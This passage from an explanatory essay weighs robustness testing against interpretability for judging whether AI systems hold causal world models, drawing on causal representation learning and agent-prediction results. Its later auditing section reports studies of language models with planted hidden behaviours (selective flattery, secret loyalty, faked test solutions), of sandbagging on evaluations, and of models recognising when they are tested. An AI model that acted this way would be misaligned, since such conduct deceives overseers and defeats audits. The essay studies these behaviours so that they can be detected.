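| Severity raised by 3 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Noise in temperature raised to 1.2 | 1 | 1.09 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Every temperature fixed at the average | 1 | 2 | 1.83 | 1 |

No fixed predictor has low regret in every row. The two that use temperature do badly when an intervention holds it constant, as a strong fever drug might. The predictor that uses only the cause has a stable error in most rows, but on the training ward its error is 11 times the best possible. It also does worst when a new strain makes every infection more severe. The strain alters the outcome's mechanism, a change that invariant causal prediction rules out by assumption.

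To match the last column, a system has to change its rule when it learns about the intervention. If someone has fixed every patient's temperature, the system must ignore temperature. If someone has fixed every patient's exposure, it must still take exposure into account. An observer can infer from these two responses that exposure influences severity and that temperature does not. (The theorem assumes that variables have finitely many values, but rounding the measurements would take care of that.)

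On the training ward, the same system gives temperature ten times the weight of exposure. Its policy can determine the causal model even though the system relies mainly on temperature, which is an effect, because the causal information is in how it adjusts its predictions. Premise 1 therefore doesn't require a system to predict from causes, and a list of the inputs a system relies on in one hospital would not show whether it meets the premise's condition.

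The findings count against premise 3 instead. Natural shifts like those in Nastl and Hardt's tasks are a poor substitute for the theorem's family of interventions, because a predictor can do well on them without adjusting to each shift.

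## When data from many environments identify hidden causal variables

A hospital can measure exposure and temperature directly, but an X-ray system receives only pixels. Causal representation learning aims to recover the hidden variables behind such raw data and the causal graph connecting them. Its theorems give conditions under which data from several environments fit only one causal structure. These theorems concern the representation a method learns, but they apply only to methods built to meet those conditions. Robustness alone does not show that a network meets them.

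### Why one environment is not enough

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that most research on causality assumes that someone has already chosen the variables. They add that even when the variables are known, learning causal relations often requires interventions or data from several environments. For example, the ordinary ward's records on infection and fever fit both the hypothesis that infection causes fever and the hypothesis that fever causes infection.

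When the variables are hidden, a single environment may not even determine what they are. Suppose an X-ray depends on the severity of a lung infection, I, and the amount of fluid in the lungs, F:

F = I + N

X-ray = f(I, F)

Here I and N are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. An alternative model could have I and N as the hidden variables, with no arrow between them, and f(I, I + N) as the X-ray. Both models produce the same distribution of X-rays, so no number of images from this ward could distinguish them.

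Suppose that on another ward a drug sets the fluid to a random level unrelated to the infection. In the first model, this changes one mechanism. In the second, N now equals F − I, so it depends on the infection, and the drug must have created a new causal influence. If we assume that interventions never do this, we can rule out the second model.

### A theorem and its conditions

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, prove that data from enough environments can identify the whole hidden model. Their theorem has five main conditions:

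- The raw data are a smooth function of the hidden variables, and different hidden values always give different data. The function can otherwise be as complicated as the process that produces an image.
- Each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise.
- Each intervention changes the mechanism of one hidden variable and adds no new causes.
- At least one intervention targets each hidden variable.
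- Each intervention is "perfect", meaning that it cuts its target off from all its causes.

The researcher has to know which data come from the unaltered environment, but not which variable each intervention targeted or how many hidden variables there are. Any two models that meet the conditions and fit all the data exactly must then have the same hidden variables, up to reordering and rescaling:

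Z′ = PΛZ

Z and Z′ are the hidden variables of the two models, Λ multiplies each variable by a nonzero constant, and P reorders them.

Because the learned variables can come in any order, a researcher would still have to find out which one is the infection. Each variable can also be rescaled by a positive or negative constant, so its units and direction are unknown. Suppose each unit of infection adds 0.5 units of fluid, but the learned infection variable is −2 times the true one. The learned effect is then −0.25. The graph correctly contains an arrow from infection to fluid, but the researcher cannot tell whether infection raises or lowers the fluid without checking some patients whose condition is known.

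Weaker interventions leave much more undetermined. If the interventions only change how a variable's causes affect it, Buchholz and colleagues can recover which variables are upstream of which, but not the full graph or the variables themselves. For example, if infection causes fluid and fluid causes breathlessness, we could not tell whether infection also causes breathlessness directly.

Missing interventions cause similar problems. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) studies the simpler case where the raw data are weighted sums of the hidden variables. It proves that one intervention per hidden variable is enough to identify the model, but that if any variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the same data. If there are more hidden variables than measured ones, variances and correlations are not enough even with a perfect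 intervention on every hidden variable, according to *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024). That paper's method also requires noise that is not normally distributed.

Buchholz and colleagues' theorem requires far fewer environments than Richens and Everitt's. With ten hidden variables, it needs ten interventions and the unaltered environment, while Richens and Everitt's needs more than a million combinations of local interventions and all their mixtures. But Buchholz and colleagues' theorem applies when the researcher sees the full distribution of the raw data instead of an agent's choices, and it relies on strong assumptions about how the hidden variables are related.

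### What stays the same across environments

The conditions for finding hidden variables depend less on causality than they appear to. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, show that 30 earlier results follow from the idea of looking for whatever stays the same across environments. This approach resembles invariant causal prediction, except that the variables are hidden.

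Their main theorem covers methods that keep all the information about the stable variables and require part of the representation to be stable across environments. If nothing else in the data could be mistaken for stable, that part contains all the information about the stable variables and nothing else. It may still mix those variables with each other. The variables that changed generally cannot be recovered unless they are independent of the stable ones. An intervention on the fluid therefore helps to isolate the infection. Separating many variables takes several interventions that leave different sets unchanged.

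Yao and colleagues tested whether the change has to be a real intervention. They simulated a chain in which variable 1 causes variable 2, which causes variable 3. They replaced variable 2 with unrelated values but let variable 3 keep responding to the old ones, which makes no sense as a physical intervention. The learned representation still predicted variables 1 and 3 well (R² of 0.86 and 0.87) and contained almost nothing about variable 2 (R² of 0.07).

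A method can therefore find causal variables without any causal information about them. Yao and colleagues conclude that working out which variables affect which usually requires causal assumptions, such as knowing that the changes were interventions. Similarly, a network can represent infection and fever without representing the effect of one on the other.

The invariance principle has had some practical success. Yao and colleagues trained networks to detect grooming in recordings of ants so that they could estimate how a chemical affected it. With ordinary training, the average bias in the estimated effect was as large as the true effect. Penalizing unequal accuracy across recordings reduced the bias to 20 percent of the true effect in one of the two setups, although too large a penalty made the results worse.

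### Why the guarantee does not cover every robust network

These theorems assume that the model has been made to meet certain conditions. Buchholz and colleagues' model must reproduce the full distribution of images in every environment, using hidden variables with a specified causal form. A network that diagnoses infections only has to give the right diagnosis, so its activations need not correspond to the variables one by one.

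Even a perfectly robust network could fail to separate the variables. Suppose a layer has one activation for infection and one for fluid. We could replace them with their sum and their difference, then adjust the next layer's weights to undo the change. The network would give the same output for every X-ray, so no robustness test could distinguish the two versions. A linear probe could still recover both variables, but neither would have its own activation. Robustness might therefore be evidence that a network uses information about the hidden variables, but not that it represents them in the form these theorems guarantee.

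In 2020, Bengio and colleagues proposed that the model with the correct causal graph should adapt fastest after an intervention, because it has fewer mechanisms to update. If so, adaptation speed could be better evidence of a model's structure than accuracy. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) tested the proposal with one cause and one effect, each with K possible values, by comparing a model with the correct arrow to one with the arrow reversed. How fast a model adapted depended mainly on how far its parameters had to move.

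When the intervention changed the cause, the reversed model's squared distance from its new optimum was at least K times the correct model's. But when the intervention changed the effect, the reversed model was sometimes closer to its new optimum. The correct model stores a separate distribution of the effect for each of the cause's K values, and after such an intervention it has to move all of them to the same new distribution. In one set of simulations of interventions on the effect, with K = 20, the reversed model adapted faster. In another, neither model had a consistent advantage. Fast adaptation can therefore point to the wrong graph unless the tester already knows which variable the intervention changed.

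### The light tunnel

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters in between. The hidden variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set all five, so they knew their true values.

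This should be an easy test, because a small network can produce realistic imitations of the images, and a network trained on the correct settings can reliably read all five from a photograph. The researchers also simulated the tunnel without the flicker and sensor noise of the real one.

Gamella and colleagues first tried Buchholz and colleagues' method, with 10,000 images from the unaltered environment and 10,000 for an intervention on each of the five variables. In the simulation, the learned variables had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true ones, and the learned graph differed from the true one by two arrows. With the real images, the correlation fell to 0.29, the graph had an average of 7.6 errors, and five runs of the method gave very different graphs. Since the main difference between the simulation and the real images was the noise, they concluded that the method is very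 sensitive to it. Buchholz and colleagues' theory can handle noise that is simply added to the data, but the tunnel's noise also depends on the filter angles.

The second method extracts what different measurements of the same state have in common. It recovered the light colours from the photographs and a set of light sensors, but failed to recover the filter angles from the photographs and the angle sensors, although those sensors measure the angles almost directly. The third method uses sequences of images and a record of which variable the researchers altered at each step. Its average score for matching the learned variables to the true ones was 0.09 with real images and 0.12 with simulated ones, where 1 is perfect.

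Noise cannot be the main reason for the last two failures, because both methods did about equally badly in the simulation. Gamella and colleagues searched widely for good training settings, but could not rule out the choice of network or too little data. The theorems assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so these results do not contradict them. They do show that a method can have an intervention on every hidden variable and still fail to learn the right representation. (The researchers chose the causal relations among the settings themselves, so the test could not show whether the methods' assumptions about hidden causes hold in nature.)

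### Prediction with and without a causal graph

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) compared networks with and without an explicit causal graph. Most of the variables were visible, but the agents' intentions were hidden. The networks predicted what would happen next in three simulated tasks: opening two doors in the right order, moving to a goal without colliding, and passing another agent in a narrow corridor.

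Skilled agents coordinate, so one agent's movement can look like the cause of another's in recorded data. To break this pattern, the researchers replaced each agent's usual action with a random one between 1 and 99 percent of the time. An algorithm then estimated a causal graph from each dataset. One type of network used the graph to reduce the influence of inputs that seemed causally irrelevant, while a comparison network of the same depth and width received every input at full strength.

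Across 1,240 trained networks and 295 datasets, better graphs went with better predictions under adversarial behaviour. The correlation between graph error and prediction error was 0.59 under otherwise similar conditions, but it was 0.69 for networks that never received a graph. The errors were correlated because a larger share of random actions improved both the graphs and the predictions. When that share was held fixed, the correlation fell to −0.01. With full observation and the same training data, networks without the graph predicted about as well overall as networks with it.

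The collision and corridor tasks were exceptions. When nearly all training actions were random, the main graph-based network had about a tenth of the comparison network's error under adversarial behaviour in these tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the overall result. The graph's effect also depended on how the researchers altered the environment. For three changes to the two-door task, the table gives the error with the graph divided by the error without it, so a number below 1 means the graph helped.

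| Change | Full observation | Partial observation |
|---|---|---|
| Longer rooms and corridors | Above 1 | 0.53 |
| Agents who walk into a wall reappear on the opposite side | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Open and closed doors swapped (error about the agents only) | 0.007 | 0.007 |

In the longer rooms, the graph helped in 87 percent of matched comparisons when the network observed only part of the environment. When the network observed everything, the graph hurt performance by suppressing useful inputs. It made no difference when the researchers changed the rule for walking into walls, because a graph shows which variables matter but not how a new rule works. Swapping the doors produced a combination that never occurred in the task. All the networks predicted the doors badly, but the graph kept those errors from degrading predictions about the agents.

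The comparison tested a fairly crude use of causal structure. The graph was an estimate, and the network used it only to adjust the overall weight of each input, not to specify which inputs affect which outputs. In the two-door task, it left 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs open regardless of the share of random actions. These results concern prediction accuracy, and a network without an explicit graph could still have learned the same causal relations in its weights. But a tester who saw only overall accuracy under full observation could not have told which networks had received a graph.

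### Which environments would be informative

Collecting data from more places is less useful than changing more mechanisms. Ghosh and colleagues showed this with tic-tac-toe, using two training sets with the same board positions, one that included random moves and one that always gave the expert's move. In every comparison, networks trained on the set with random moves were better at predicting the results of unfamiliar moves.

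Real shifts rarely provide a separate, perfect intervention on each hidden variable. A drug may weaken the effect of infection on fluid without removing it, and a new hospital usually changes several variables at once. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) shows that interventions on several variables at once can still be enough to identify the hidden variables, but only when the raw data are weighted sums of them.

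The tests must also include wards where confusing two hidden variables, such as infection and fluid, would lead to the wrong treatment. Success on such wards would be good evidence that the system's policy distinguishes the variables, although its activations could still mix them.

The hardest condition to check is that every hidden variable has changed in at least one environment, because the tester may not know what the hidden variables are. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, the random moves never changed whose turn it was. Networks without a causal graph learned to link the player to the board position, and did badly when a player moved twice in a row. More random moves made the problem worse. Ghosh and colleagues could identify the missing variation because they knew the rules of the game.

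## Whether robustness testing can replace interpretability

A regulator has some reason to rely on robustness tests alone when assessing a hospital system. The tests don't require access to the system's weights or activations, and they measure how well it chooses treatments, which is what patients and doctors care about. Interpretability can be a poor guide to performance, since the taxi network trained on random walks had an accurate map and still got lost on unusual detours. In theory, an observer can even extract a world model from a capable agent just by querying it.

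Most practical questions about a system concern what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Robustness tests could replace interpretability for these questions if the behaviour seen in testing were enough to predict behaviour in new situations.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer can predict an agent from its behaviour. It assumes that the agent acts as if it had a causal model and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The paper makes no claim about the agent's actual cognitive architecture, so its results concern what an observer can infer from behaviour rather than what a network represents.

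The observer watches the agent in one environment and sees its decisions, the circumstances and the outcomes. The agent has to try every decision at least occasionally, so that the observer can see what each one does. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its own decisions in that environment:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

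Here P̂ is the probability according to the agent's model, P is the true probability, and V stands for all the variables. This assumption is generous because it means that a grounded hospital system already has a fully accurate model of what its treatments do on the ordinary ward.

The environment then changes. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision d*, the observer needs an alternative d that is better according to every model that fits the observations:

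min (E[Y | shift, d] − E[Y | shift, d*]) > 0

Y is the utility, and the minimum is over all those models. If even one of them favours d*, the agent might be using that model.

### Two models that fit the same behaviour

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Let Z be a blood-pressure reading, either 0 or 1, and let Y = 1 if the patient recovers. Patients come in five equally common types, which differ in hidden ways such as fitness. On the ordinary ward, 40 percent recover with treatment 0 and 60 percent with treatment 1.

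Some patients now start taking a second drug that sets Z to 1. The table shows which treatments would work for them according to two possible models, A and B.

| Patient type | Usual Z | What works on the ordinary ward | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
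| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

Under do(Z = 1), model A gives an expected utility of 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1. Model B gives 0.8 and 0.4. A system with model A would therefore choose treatment 1, and a system with model B would choose treatment 0.

Both models predict outcomes in the ordinary ward perfectly, so testing the system on ordinary patients, however many, could not show which model it uses. But if model A is true and the system uses model B, only 20 percent of the patients on the drug will recover when 80 percent could have.

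### When the observer can rule out a decision

The two models agree about types 1 and 4, because those patients already have Z = 1 and the drug changes nothing for them. The ordinary ward provides no evidence about how the other 60 percent would respond at Z = 1, so the models can disagree about those patients.

Among types 1 and 4, treatment 1 cures 40 percent of all patients and treatment 0 cures 20 percent, a difference of 0.2. The remaining patients could raise or lower that difference by up to 0.6. The advantage of treatment 1 is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't tell which treatment is better.

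Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for ruling out a decision. When the observer knows nothing else about the patient, it reduces to

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d*(Z = z, Y = 0) − 1 > 0

In the example, with treatment 1 as d and treatment 0 as d*, the left side is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The condition is exact, so whenever it fails, two models can fit all the observations and recommend different decisions.

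This condition is easier to satisfy if the new situation was already common in the old environment. Among patients with Z = 1, treatment 1 cures everyone and treatment 0 cures half. If those rates stayed the same, the observer could rule out treatment 0 once more than two-thirds of ordinary patients had Z = 1. Past behaviour is therefore a fairly good guide when a shift makes a familiar situation more common, but a poor one when the shift puts most patients in a situation that used to be rare.

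Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range, provided the agent is grounded in those too. If the agent learns only that blood pressure will work differently after the shift, but not how, the observer can't rule anything out, whatever the earlier data. The range also widens if the agent's model is slightly wrong. Allowing an error of 0.1 in its probabilities lowers the minimum advantage of treatment 1 from −0.4 to −0.55.

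Some questions about a system's internal model can't be answered from its behaviour. Suppose 70 percent of the patients in one group recover with a treatment, and the hospital asks whether the system's model implies that the same share would have recovered if those patients had belonged to another group. One standard definition of fairness requires this. Bellot and colleagues prove that the system's behaviour is compatible with a model that implies any rate from 0 to 100 percent. This holds whatever the actual recovery rate is, so behaviour can never show that the system is even close to fair in this sense.

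### Asking the system, or looking inside it

The hospital can easily distinguish models A and B by telling the system about the drug and recording which treatment it chooses, as the observer does in Richens and Everitt's proof. Bellot and colleagues' limits apply to an observer who has to predict the choice without trying the intervention. A tester who can try it doesn't need to predict the choice, but does have to think of the drug first.

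Information about the structure of the system's model would also help. Suppose the observer knew that the model had no hidden factor affecting both blood pressure and recovery. The recovery rates among patients who already have Z = 1 would then apply to everyone on the drug. The system would predict that treatment 1 cures all of them and treatment 0 cures half, so it would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that weaker assumptions of this kind also narrow the range.

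This is a good argument for interpretability. If researchers could read that one structural fact from the activations, they could predict a choice that they couldn't predict from even unlimited data from the ordinary ward. But the argument requires premise 2, that the network represents the causal model its policy determines. The lookup-table machine would not represent that model, so researchers could not read the fact from it.

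### Conditions that testers do not try

A system can behave well in every test and badly under a condition that none of the tests included. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. A tester who never claimed to work there would have no reason to suspect this behaviour.

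Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that audits without access to a model's internals missed behaviour tied to a narrow condition when the auditors didn't know whom it favoured, and often missed it even when they did.

More testing of the same kind is an inefficient way to find such conditions. If a condition occurs in one of every million conversations, ten thousand random tests would have about a 1 percent chance of including it, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

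Tests can only imitate the conditions of real use, and current models often seem to detect the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested the model for deception and sabotage, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples, or 50.6 percent at the highest reasoning setting. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI saw more signs of evaluation awareness in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

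Recognising a test won't necessarily change how a model behaves. But testers usually assume that it doesn't, and their conclusions depend on that assumption. If Z = 1 in Bellot and colleagues' condition means that the system is in real use, and all the data come from tests, then both probabilities are zero and the left side is −1, the lowest possible value. Without some assumption connecting tests to real use, the observer therefore can't rule anything out. Monitoring after release would supply the missing data, but only once people had begun to rely on the system.

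### Audits with different kinds of access

Several experiments have compared methods by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. In the best-known, by Marks and colleagues in 2025, four teams looked for a hidden objective that involved exploiting flaws in the model's reward. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four found it. Lamerton and Roger report that sparse autoencoders, which separate activations into more interpretable features, can recover hidden objectives in this kind of audit, but that direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions.

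Later auditors did much worse at a harder task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities by underperforming on tests. One team prepared five models, and another team had to identify which ones were sandbagging. The auditors' access increased in stages.

| Stage | Methods available | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
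| Trial with simple models | Reading transcripts, prompting | 40 person-hours | Mostly successful, but missed one sandbagger |
| Final, first phase | The same, plus probes for deception | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Final, second phase | The same, plus further training of the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

In the first phase of the final, the auditors missed a sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked genuine. The honest models looked suspicious because they had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. Probes did better than transcripts and correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks. But the odd habits also caused false alarms in the probes, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust the probes.

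Further training was the most effective method. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. However, further training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. This method requires modifying the model but not interpreting its activations.

The experiment had only one team of auditors and ten models, so it can't establish how often each method works. The preparers also trained the sandbagging in directly, and models that developed it in some other way might be easier or harder to catch.

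Sheshadri and colleagues made a larger comparison by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without using activations. It had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On the easiest group of models to audit, they raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the hardest group, no tool of either type added more than 2.1 points.

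The model that flattered Anthropic researchers is an example of how the best tools worked. Chatting with the model rarely exposed the flattery, and none of the activation tools helped. But when the agent had the model write the *user's* side of the conversation, it wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

These results favour black-box methods, but they don't show that robustness testing is enough. The successful tools searched for the condition that the testers had failed to state, whereas robustness testing measures performance across a stated set of shifts. They also needed more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window provides, and even the best tool failed in 42 percent of runs.

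The comparison may also understate what activations can contribute, because the agent often failed to use good evidence. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a network trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks that involved uncovering a secret. However, Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted behaviours may leave clearer traces in the activations than behaviours that emerge more diffusely.

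In most of these audits, the hidden fact was about the model's policy, and activations were useful mainly for suggesting what to test. For example, one agent used an autoencoder to find features related to AI governance, then asked the model about specific laws until it revealed a bias against AI regulation. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) accordingly treats black-box and white-box methods as complementary, along with searching the training data for the origins of suspicious behaviour.

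### Where tests are enough

Tests can replace interpretability when the hospital knows which shift is coming. If it plans to introduce the blood-pressure drug, it can try the system on a small, closely supervised group of patients taking the drug. The result will be more informative than anything researchers are currently likely to learn from the activations.

Robustness tests can also be enough when mistakes do little harm, are easy to notice and can be reversed. A system that predicts missed appointments might fail under a condition nobody tested, but staff would notice the empty slots and could stop using it. The same failure rate could be unacceptable in a system that controls drug doses for thousands of patients at once.

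A hospital that only wants to know which of two systems makes fewer errors on its own patients should compare their errors. It doesn't need to know whether either system represents infection.

Robustness tests are not enough when a rare failure could be catastrophic and nobody can list the conditions that might cause it, especially if the system may detect that it is being tested or someone may have tampered with its training. They also cannot settle questions about the system's internals, such as whether the network represents the effect of infection on fever, because systems with the same policy can differ internally.

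Interpretability doesn't automatically fill these gaps. The sandbagging auditors had probes and still misclassified most of the models. A hospital in this position might have to limit what the system can do, for instance by requiring a doctor to approve every dose, until it has better evidence of either kind.

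## Whether robustness can validate an interpretability claim

Robustness tests could also check interpretability researchers' claims about a network. Suppose a researcher has studied the hospital network only on ordinary patients and concludes that it uses a causal model of infection and fever. The ward with the fever drug is a fair test of that conclusion, because the researcher did not use that ward to reach it.

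*Position* (2026), a paper on why AI researchers should study training, recommends treating interpretability claims as scientific hypotheses that predict when a network will generalise, when it will fail, and which interventions would change its behaviour. The paper suggests testing these claims on distribution shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. Such tests measure behaviour, but the claims are about what a network represents or how it computes its output.

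### Predicting which rule a network will follow

Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their bracket experiment. Their transformers all judged familiar strings correctly, but on unfamiliar ones some checked the nesting and others just counted brackets. The researchers asked whether they could tell these networks apart from their internal activity on familiar strings alone.

Li and colleagues examined attention, the weights that determine how much information a transformer takes from each position in its input. A transformer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. In a properly nested string, counting from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. In "())(" they do at the third bracket, which makes that position a violation. The researchers looked for heads whose attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80 percent of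 the familiar strings that contained both.

Among networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head went on to reject most of the improperly nested strings. But only 68 percent of the networks that rejected most of them had such a head, so its absence was less informative. None of the single-layer networks, which never learned the nesting rule, had one.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict the behaviour of networks they had not used to fit the predictor. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting network, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column covers networks whose combination of depth and weight decay (a training setting that discourages large weights) was missing from the fitting data.

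| Predictor | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With familiar settings, how a network was built and trained predicted its rule better than its internals did. With new settings, that information was almost useless, and looking inside the network helped. But general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did about as well as the heads that track violations. The result shows that attention contains information about the rule, but gives little reason to prefer Li and colleagues' interpretation.

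They also studied 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while one that moves the main verb's auxiliary correctly produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The training sentences fitted both rules. Networks with an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences were more likely to follow the correct rule, with a score of 0.76. The networks differed almost only in their random seeds, so training settings could not explain the result.

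### Why a good predictor can be causally wrong

A natural explanation is that the networks use these heads to check the nesting. To test this, Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket networks to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. If the heads carried out the nesting rule, the change should have made the networks follow the rule less reliably.

The effect of flattening attention depended on the type of head. Some heads consistently attend to violations, and in networks with this type, flattening weakened the nesting rule. A second type attends to violations only if the final bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise attends to the other positions. In networks with this type, flattening strengthened the rule. Both types were more common in networks that followed the rule, but the second type seems to have interfered with it.

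Li and colleagues found this reversal when they classified heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, but a quarter of the heads of the second type had behaved differently on familiar strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is what the predictor used, flattening tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The signal used for prediction was therefore less causally misleading than the reversal suggests. Li and colleagues present the reversal as proof that what predicts a behaviour can differ from what causes it, not as a general result.

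Certain heads can predict whether a network follows the nesting rule without helping it do so, because prediction only requires a correlation. Training that teaches a network the rule may also produce these heads as a side effect. A researcher could then use the heads to identify networks that follow the rule, even if removing the heads left the rule intact. This seems to have happened in the networks that form questions, where disabling the heads changed accuracy under shift by less than one percentage point on average.

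Li and colleagues also found the correlation across hundreds of networks, after observing how each behaved under the shift. A hospital usually has one network and wants to know how it will behave on a ward where nobody has tried it. Without similar networks to compare, the hospital needs an account of how its own network works, so causal evidence matters more.

Interventions on activations can also mislead. Flattening the attention reduced the bracket networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated, at 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. If so, disabling part of the hospital network might change no treatments for ordinary patients but many on the drugged ward. Researchers therefore have to intervene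 on a part under a given shift to find out what it does under that shift.

### Predicting which answers will be correct

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied a single network at a time and asked which of its answers would be right. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on five tasks:

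- finding the name that appears only once in a sentence
- deciding whether a price lies between two limits
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice questions
- following an instruction to hide any knowledge of Harry Potter

Earlier researchers had worked out a simple causal model of at least part of how language models do each task. For cities, this causal model is a chain of three variables: the city, its country, and the answer. Huang and colleagues located the middle variable in the activations by looking for directions along which swapping activations between runs had the predicted effect.

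Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether an answer came from this mechanism. Suppose the language model answers "Japan" to an unusually worded question about Kyoto. The researchers copy the activations that represent the country into several runs on ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, such as one about Lyon. If the answers in those runs change to "Japan", the copied activations are enough to produce the answer whatever the rest of the question looks like. The score is

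(number of swaps that give the expected answer) / (number of swaps)

A high score predicts that the original answer is correct. The method assumes that correct answers come from the known mechanism and that most errors occur when the model departs from it. The method could miss an error where the model represents the wrong country but otherwise processes it normally, because the swaps would then reproduce the wrong answer.

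Value probing, a method that needs less compute, trains a classifier to predict the variable's value from the same activations. It treats an uncertain prediction as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with ordinary probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. Half of the test answers were right and half were wrong, so a predictor could not score well by always predicting a right answer. Without this balance, that strategy would be correct 97 percent of the time for a model with 97 percent accuracy. The next table shows one shift per task, with scores that mean the same as in the bracket experiment but apply to right and wrong answers.

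| Task and shift | Best confidence measure | Probe at the end of the question | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Country of a city, unusual examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

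Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts tested, and its average score was about 14 percent higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage came mainly from its robustness to shift. On familiar questions about prices, the ordinary probe scored higher (0.96 against 0.91), but the probe's score fell sharply when the currency symbol changed.

In the city task, the prompt began with two worked examples from one country, and the choice of country determined how severe the shift was. With examples from Vietnam, the model named the right country 89 percent of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 percent and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

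These comparisons change both the method and the activations it uses. Huang and colleagues also trained the same type of probe on two sets of activations, one representing the causal variable and the other representing background details. Over the ten shifts, the probe on causal activations averaged 0.78 and the probe on background activations averaged 0.68, with the causal probe doing better on seven. This supports the claim that causally relevant features are better predictors under shift, although the advantage is smaller and less consistent than the one for counterfactual simulation.

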